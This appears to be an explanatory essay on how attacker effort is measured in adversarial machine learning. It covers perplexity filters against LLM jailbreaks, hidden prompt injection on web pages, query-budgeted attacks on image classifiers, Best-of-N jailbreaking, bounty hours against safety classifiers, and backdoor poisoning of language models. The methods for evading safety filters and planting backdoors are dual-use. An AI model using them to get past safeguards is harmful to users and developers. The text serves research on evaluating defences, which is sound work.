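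A prompt's perplexity has to stay below 38,276 in every window. If all seven pairs in a window have a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity is 100. If one of them instead has a probability of 1 in a billion, the perplexity rises only to 1,000, so a single odd word doesn't push the prompt over the limit. If all seven have a probability of 1 in a million, the perplexity is 1 million.

Boreiko and colleagues chose that threshold so that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass the filter. It limits how often the filter blocks ordinary text and is not based on attackers' behavior.

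They tested five attacks on ten open models of up to 13 billion parameters, using 300 harmful requests. The filter stopped nearly everything from the two attacks that search for strings of tokens. They then adapted all five attacks to the filter. The average success rate of the random-search attack with the 25-token suffix fell only from 89% without the filter to 82% with it. Zou and colleagues' attack fell from 28% to 24%. The three attacks designed to produce fluent text had averaged between 10% and 22% without the filter, and stayed below 20% with it. Testing only the unadapted attacks would have made fluent attacks look like the main danger.

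On Llama 2 7B, the adapted random search succeeded 63% of the time at the original threshold. When Boreiko and colleagues tightened the threshold so that only 95% of ordinary text passed, the search had difficulty exceeding 25%. They doubted that users would accept so many rejections of ordinary text.

Even the lenient threshold rejected many requests in some languages other than English. When Boreiko and colleagues translated the 300 requests, the filter rejected 68.7% of them in Finnish and 29.0% in German, but none in Chinese and only one in English. The filter's counts came from mostly English text, so it could rate an ordinary Finnish sentence as more unusual than a carefully chosen string of nonsense.

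Scoring adds its own uncertainty. For an image classifier, a tester only has to compare two labels, but scoring a jailbreak means deciding whether the answer is harmful and relevant. With thousands of answers, another model usually makes that decision. Boreiko and colleagues labelled 2,000 answers by hand to compare six such judges. The one they used missed 18% of the successful jailbreaks and another missed 52%, so two papers using different judges could report very different success rates for the same attack under the same budget.

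A chatbot attacker needs fluent prompts only if something checks for fluency. The perplexity limit is realistic for a service that runs a perplexity filter, which NVIDIA's documentation recommends, but for other services it excludes attacks that would work. The limit also applies only to a single message, while *Towards Realistic Guarantees* cites research in which pressure over several turns raised success rates by up to 32 percentage points. Boreiko and colleagues also recorded the computation each attack used, since neither fluency nor length reflects how much work it took to find a prompt.

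### When length limits an attacker

Some attackers can't type into the chat, so they put instructions in something the model will read for someone else, such as a web page, an email or a product review. Researchers call this prompt injection. The attacker controls only some of the text that accompanies the user's request and the developer's instructions, which stay unchanged.

The length of an attack matters when its text has to fit in a limited space. At about four characters per token, 25 tokens take up roughly 100 characters, which would fit in most product reviews but not in a title limited to 60 characters. A few hundred example conversations would fit in neither. Some applications also split long documents into passages and give the model only the ones that seem relevant, so the model may receive only part of a long injected text. In a document that several people edit, someone is more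 likely to notice a long addition.

An attacker who owns a web page can put as much text on it as the model will read, and can hide that text from visitors with white letters on a white background, as spammers did with innocent words. A test that caps injected text at 25 tokens may be about right for the title of a calendar invitation, but for a web page it would leave out longer texts that take the attacker almost no extra effort.

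## Queries, computing, hours and money, 2017 to 2026: measuring the attacker's work

Limits on a prompt's length or fluency do not account for the failed attempts before it. Researchers who attacked image classifiers through paid online services faced this problem earlier, because they paid for every attempt.

### Queries with a price

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, limited the attacker's queries as well as the L∞ size of the change. A query limit can reflect limited time or money. Clarifai, which sold access to a detector of sexual images, charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. Earlier attacks needed about a million queries, which would have cost about $2,400 for one picture.

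Their attack follows PGD, but it has to estimate the gradient from the classifier's answers. It adds a faint random pattern u to the picture, then subtracts the same pattern, and compares the probabilities that the classifier reports for the label the attacker wants. Averaging over n patterns gives

g ≈ (1 / 2nσ) Σ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ,

where P is the reported probability and σ sets the strength of the pattern. Each pattern takes two queries. With 50 patterns per step, a limit of 10,000 queries allows 100 steps.

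The number of queries depends heavily on how much the classifier reveals. In every row of the table, the change is limited to 0.05 and the attacker wants one particular wrong label. The last column applies Clarifai's price to these results, although they come from a different classifier.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries | Cost at $2.40 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
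| The top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

Hiding the classifier's probabilities increases the attacker's work more than 200-fold, but it doesn't make the classifier more robust, because the attack stays within the same limit on pixel changes.

### How the counts fell

*SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2020) gives a short history of these counts for ImageNet pictures. For attackers who could see probabilities, the number of queries fell from hundreds of thousands to under 1,000. For those who could see only the label, it fell from about a million to tens of thousands and then to a few thousand. Researchers had already been using much the same basic techniques since 1997, querying a detector to try to remove hidden watermarks from pictures.

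*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) describes one of the simplest attacks, and one of the cheaper ones. The attack takes a small step in a random direction and keeps it if the probability of the correct label falls. Otherwise, it tries a step in the opposite direction. Its two versions needed medians of 944 and 582 queries. At Google's price of $1.50 per 1,000 queries, 582 would cost 87 cents, while some rival attacks could cost up to $150 per picture. Because of the cost, Guo and colleagues tried only one rival on Google's service.

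Their method has a simple exchange rate between the number of steps and the size of the change. All the steps are at right angles to one another, so after T steps of length s the L2 length of the change is at most

s√T.

An attacker who halves the step length can take four times as many steps within the same L2 limit, so a query count means little without the size limit. The Boundary Attack, one of the earliest label-only methods, originally needed over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) used it to reach a median L2 distance of 10 on ImageNet with 4,555 queries.

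A median query count can also hide failures. Guo and colleagues tested two versions of an attack that aimed for a particular wrong label. The version with the lower median, 4,854 queries, still had not succeeded on about 2.5% of pictures after 60,000 queries. The other version had a median of 7,038 and succeeded on every picture.

Query limits soon became conventions, as pixel limits had. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) took its pixel limit of 0.05 and its query limit of 10,000 from an earlier paper. For comparison, it reports that PGD with full access to the gradients succeeded on 99.9% of pictures with an average of 20 queries.

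*Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Park, Miller and McLaughlin, 2024) used much lower query limits. It justified its maximum of 1,000 queries by noting that some systems can process more than 1,000 images per second, but hardware speed doesn't show how many queries a defender would tolerate. The table shows success rates against one CIFAR-10 network for the paper's own attack, SQBA, and two older attacks.

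| Query limit | HopSkipJump | Sign-OPT | SQBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2% | 8.5% | 38.4% |
| 250 | 9.7% | 10.5% | 52.1% |
| 500 | 33.2% | 11.4% | 66.1% |
| 1,000 | 60.5% | 32.1% | 82.0% |

Sign-OPT performs better than HopSkipJump at 100 queries but much worse at 500, so a test at a single query limit can mislead, just as a test at a single ε can.

SQBA's early advantage comes from a second network, which the attacker owns and can study without querying the target. Park and colleagues assume that the attacker can download a suitable one, and the query count excludes the work of finding or training it. The advantage depends on how similar the two networks are. Against a version of the target trained with PGD, SQBA succeeded 22.5% of the time at 1,000 queries, compared with 22.1% for HopSkipJump.

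### When some queries cost more than others

A paid service charges the same for every picture, but a social network doesn't treat all uploads alike. It publishes a holiday photograph and may suspend an account that keeps posting banned images. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore price the two outcomes separately:

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the classifier marks as bad, c₀ is the basic price of any query and c_flagged is the extra price of a flagged one. In their tests of existing attacks, at least half of the queries were flagged.

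Much of this comes from binary search. The attacker has the original picture, which the classifier flags, and an altered one, which it accepts, and wants to find the point between them where the classifier's decision changes. Repeatedly testing the midpoint and halving the interval finds one position among 1,000 in about ten queries, roughly five of which are flagged. Moving in small steps from the accepted picture can take hundreds of queries, but only one is flagged.

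Debenedetti and colleagues tried both approaches on a commercial detector, using an attack called RayS. The ordinary version needed fewer queries than the stealthy one, 225 against 311, but more of them were flagged, 172 against 79. If a platform restricts an account after seven violations, as Meta's published policy did, the ordinary version uses up 25 accounts and the stealthy one 12. By the formula, the two versions cost the same when c_flagged = 0.92c₀, so the stealthy version is cheaper whenever a flag costs the attacker about as much as an ordinary upload or more.

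For L2 attacks, the trade-off is much worse. The ordinary attack made 953 flagged and 799 unflagged queries. The stealthiest one cut flagged queries by a factor of about 1.6 but made about 1,400 times as many unflagged ones, so it avoided 342 flags by making 1.1 million more unflagged queries. That is worthwhile only if a flagged query is at least as bad for the attacker as 3,300 unflagged ones. Debenedetti and colleagues guessed from Facebook's and Twitter's rules that the true ratio was between 1,000 and 10,000, so it is unclear whether the stealthiest attack is worthwhile.

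Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that stealthy attacks ignore the number of unflagged queries. In their example, an account on X can make 2,400 posts a day and loses access after ten violations. An attack with 100 flagged queries and a million unflagged ones needs 10 accounts for the flagged queries and about 400 for the rest. Their own search counts each flagged query as c unflagged ones and divides the remaining interval in the ratio 1 : c instead of in half, with the shorter part on the accepted side. At c = 1,000, the weighted query total for ordinary binary search was about 2.5 times as high.

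The attacker needs 400 accounts only if they won't wait. One account could send the same million posts in about 14 months, so the number of accounts needed depends on the deadline.

Both formulas also assume that each flag adds the same amount to the cost. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that a few hundred flagged queries are more than enough to alert a defender. If the defender investigates after 50 flags and blocks the attack, reducing the number of flags from 172 to 79 doesn't help the attacker.

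### Adding computing time to the norm

An attacker with a copy of the model pays for computing instead of queries. Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, put this into the budget itself:

B = ‖δ‖ₚ + θ · T,

where ‖δ‖ₚ is the size of the change under the chosen norm, T is the computing time needed to find it, and θ is the importance of time relative to size. At θ = 0 this is the usual norm budget. At θ = 2, time counts twice as much as the change.

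Consider two attacks on MNIST. The strongest L2 attack in the study reduced the network's accuracy to below 1% with a change of 0.12 on a rescaled L2 measure, and Carlini and Wagner's needed 0.24. Suppose that the first takes 0.4 units of time and the second 0.1. (These times are invented for the example.)

| θ | Strongest L2 attack | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
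| 1 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.44 |

With a total budget of 0.5, an attacker who ignores time can use either and would choose the first. At θ = 1, the first exceeds the budget.

Sheatsley and colleagues built 576 attacks by recombining the parts of known ones, and tested them on seven data sets covering images, network traffic, phishing and malware. Some attacks used prohibitive amounts of the budget when it included time. One slow part is calculating how every input value affects every possible label, as Papernot and colleagues' saliency map requires. For a CIFAR-10 picture, that means calculating 30,720 numbers at each step.

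Counting time didn't always change which attacks ranked best. On MNIST, the L∞ ranking stayed much the same at every θ, while the L0 ranking changed as soon as time had any weight. The ranking also depended on the target network. In one comparison that ignored time, the ten best L2 attacks on an ordinary MNIST network had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on a network trained to resist attack.

Unlike the norm alone, the formula uses a rate, θ, to convert time into distance, and θ has no natural value. T also depends on the machine (a chip that is twice as fast halves it), so two laboratories that use the same θ can rank the same attacks differently.

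### Work before and after the input arrives

*ROOM* (Guesmi, Khasawneh and colleagues, 2022) considers attackers who must alter live video or sound as it arrives. For video at 25 frames per second, they have 40 milliseconds per frame. The paper gives them two time budgets, one for preparation and one for the work that can begin only when the input is known.

Their attack prepares a pattern in advance from similar pictures, then uses it as PGD's starting point. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ limit of 0.03, it reached a 60% success rate at 200 pictures per second. Ordinary PGD processed 1.4 pictures per second at the same success rate. On MNIST, the advantage almost disappeared with more PGD steps. After 5 steps, the network's accuracy was 47.7% with the prepared pattern and 89.5% with a random start. After 40 steps, it was 0% with the prepared pattern and 0.2% with a random start.

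An attacker can reuse the preparation on later pictures from the same category. An hour of preparation adds six minutes per picture when spread over ten pictures, and 36 milliseconds when spread over 100,000.

### Repeated attempts on a language model

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a request that fails once may succeed on a later try. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured success against the number of attempts, using many altered versions of each harmful request. With 10,000 attempts per request, they succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both models from 2024. The success rate followed a power law,

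−log(success rate) ≈ a · N^(−b),

where N is the number of attempts and a and b are constants fitted to the results. This lets a tester estimate the rate at a large N from a smaller sample.

Gradual growth of this kind can occur when some requests are much harder than others. If each attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose p is 1 in 100 for half of the requests and 1 in 10,000 for the other half. The average success rate is then 32% after 100 attempts and 82% after 10,000, but a developer who reports only the rate after one attempt would report 0.5%.

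Attempts are easy to count and price. If one reply costs a tenth of a cent, 10,000 cost $10. But if the provider closes an account after ten flagged requests, the same search could use up 1,000 accounts, which would cost more than the replies. The attacker also needs a way to recognise successful attempts. A judge that mistakes one refusal in 1,000 for an answer would report ten false successes in 10,000 refusals.

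Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured the computing used by both attacker and defender in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They found that attacks succeeded steadily more often as attackers used more computing, even against models trained to resist them. For every model they studied, extra computing helped the attacker more than it helped a defender using adversarial training. They thought the balance might eventually favour the defender for larger models.

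Defenders can also use more computing while the model is answering. Zaremba and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, gave OpenAI's reasoning models more time to think. In many of their tests the attack's success rate fell towards zero as thinking time grew, though there were important exceptions. A test that limits the attacker's computing therefore also needs to state how much the defender used. Unlike the attacker, the defender pays for extra thinking on every request, even when nobody is attacking.

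### Hours and prizes

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues put a great deal of effort into attacking twelve published defences for language models, adapting their attacks to each one. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The low original figures had measured how hard the first testers tried. In a separate contest with $20,000 in prizes, more than 500 participants collectively defeated all the defences it covered.

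Companies have started to report such human effort in hours. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that check what goes into a chatbot and what comes out. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get past an early version, for rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions. That version also refused many harmless requests.

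Anthropic then put a more usable version online for a week in February 2025, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours in total attacking it. Four of them passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

The 3,700 hours spent on the second system average 11 hours per person and include everyone who failed, so the total doesn't measure how long it takes to break the system. Adding a thousand beginners would have raised it without making the filter any stronger. The time each successful participant needed would be a better measure of the attacker's work, as would the share of skilled participants who succeeded within a given number of hours.

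The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported attack times in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Its experts took about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model and more than 7 hours in another, released six months later. The forty-fold increase is a meaningful comparison because the testers were roughly the same. It doesn't measure how long the attack would take a beginner, or an expert who had already broken a similar filter.

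The hours spent finding an attack can matter little once it is reused. At $100 an hour, seven hours of expert work cost $700. If the attack works for 1,000 requests before the developer fixes the weakness, the search adds 70 cents to each. Someone who copies a published jailbreak spends only minutes. The hours therefore measure the first attacker's work, while the number of others who benefit depends on how quickly the developer responds.

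Prize money is a rough measure of the skill an attack takes. An unclaimed prize shows only that nobody who tried, and was willing to hand over the method, succeeded in the time available. Someone who expects to earn more by keeping the method secret has no reason to enter.

AI agents that write prompts, test them and learn from the replies change the cost of an attack again, because they replace hours of labour with computing. If an agent could do the same seven-hour search for $50, a budget based on the expert's wages would overstate the cost by a factor of 14. The agent could also run many searches at once and finish seven hours of work in less time. A figure in expert hours therefore needs to include the date and the tools the experts had.

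### Poisoned training data: a share or a number

In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds examples to a model's training data. Poisoning differs from evasion because it changes the model, but it shows how the choice of unit can distort a budget. Researchers have often stated the attacker's limit as a share of the training data.

In 2008, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, reported a 1% limit on the attacker's share of the training messages. The attackers wanted the filter to block legitimate mail, so they sent messages full of ordinary words, which the filter then learned to associate with spam. With 10,000 messages in the training set, 1% was 101 attack messages.

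One version of those messages contained an English dictionary of 98,568 words. Nelson and colleagues point out that 204 such messages, or 2% of the mail, held seven times as many tokens as all the original messages. At 1%, the attack would therefore have supplied about 78% of the tokens, so the attacker's share of the data depends on whether one counts messages or tokens.

For this filter, though, a share does predict the effect. SpamBayes gives each word a raw score of

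s / (s + h),

where s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate ones. Suppose the training set has 5,000 of each, and a word occurs in 1% of the legitimate messages and in no spam. Its score is 0. After 101 attack messages, s is 101/5,101, or 2%, and the score rises to 0.66. If the training set were ten times larger, the same 101 messages would raise it only to 0.17, and the attacker would need 1,010 to get back to 0.66. (SpamBayes also adjusts the scores of rare words, which this leaves out.)

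Adding clean text doesn't seem to dilute the poison in a language model's training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

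The 250 documents contained roughly 420,000 tokens. The table shows their share of the training data and how many documents of the same length would make up 1% of it. The last row is for a hypothetical larger data set.

| Training tokens | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed for 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 0.0035% | 71,000 |
| 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1.5 million |
| 10 trillion | 0.000004% | 60 million |

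The attacker writes the same 250 documents in each row, but measuring them as a share of the data makes the attack look more than 800 times smaller in the last row than in the first. A developer who tested only against a fixed 1% would make the opposite mistake of assuming that the attacker's work grows in proportion to the data. Souly and colleagues tested a simple kind of misbehaviour on models far smaller than today's largest, so the figure of 250 may not hold for other goals or for the last row.

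Counting documents doesn't measure how hard it is to get them into the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) put a price on this step in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Large image collections are often lists of web addresses, and some of the domains had expired and were for sale. The researchers calculated that an attacker could have controlled 40,000 of the roughly 400 million images listed in LAION-400M (0.01%) for $60, or 0.15 cents per image.

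At the same rate, 1% of the list would cost $6,000. But a sensible buyer would start with the domains that supply the most images per dollar, so each further image would cost more, and the supply of expired domains would run out. The $60 excludes the time spent working out which domains to buy.
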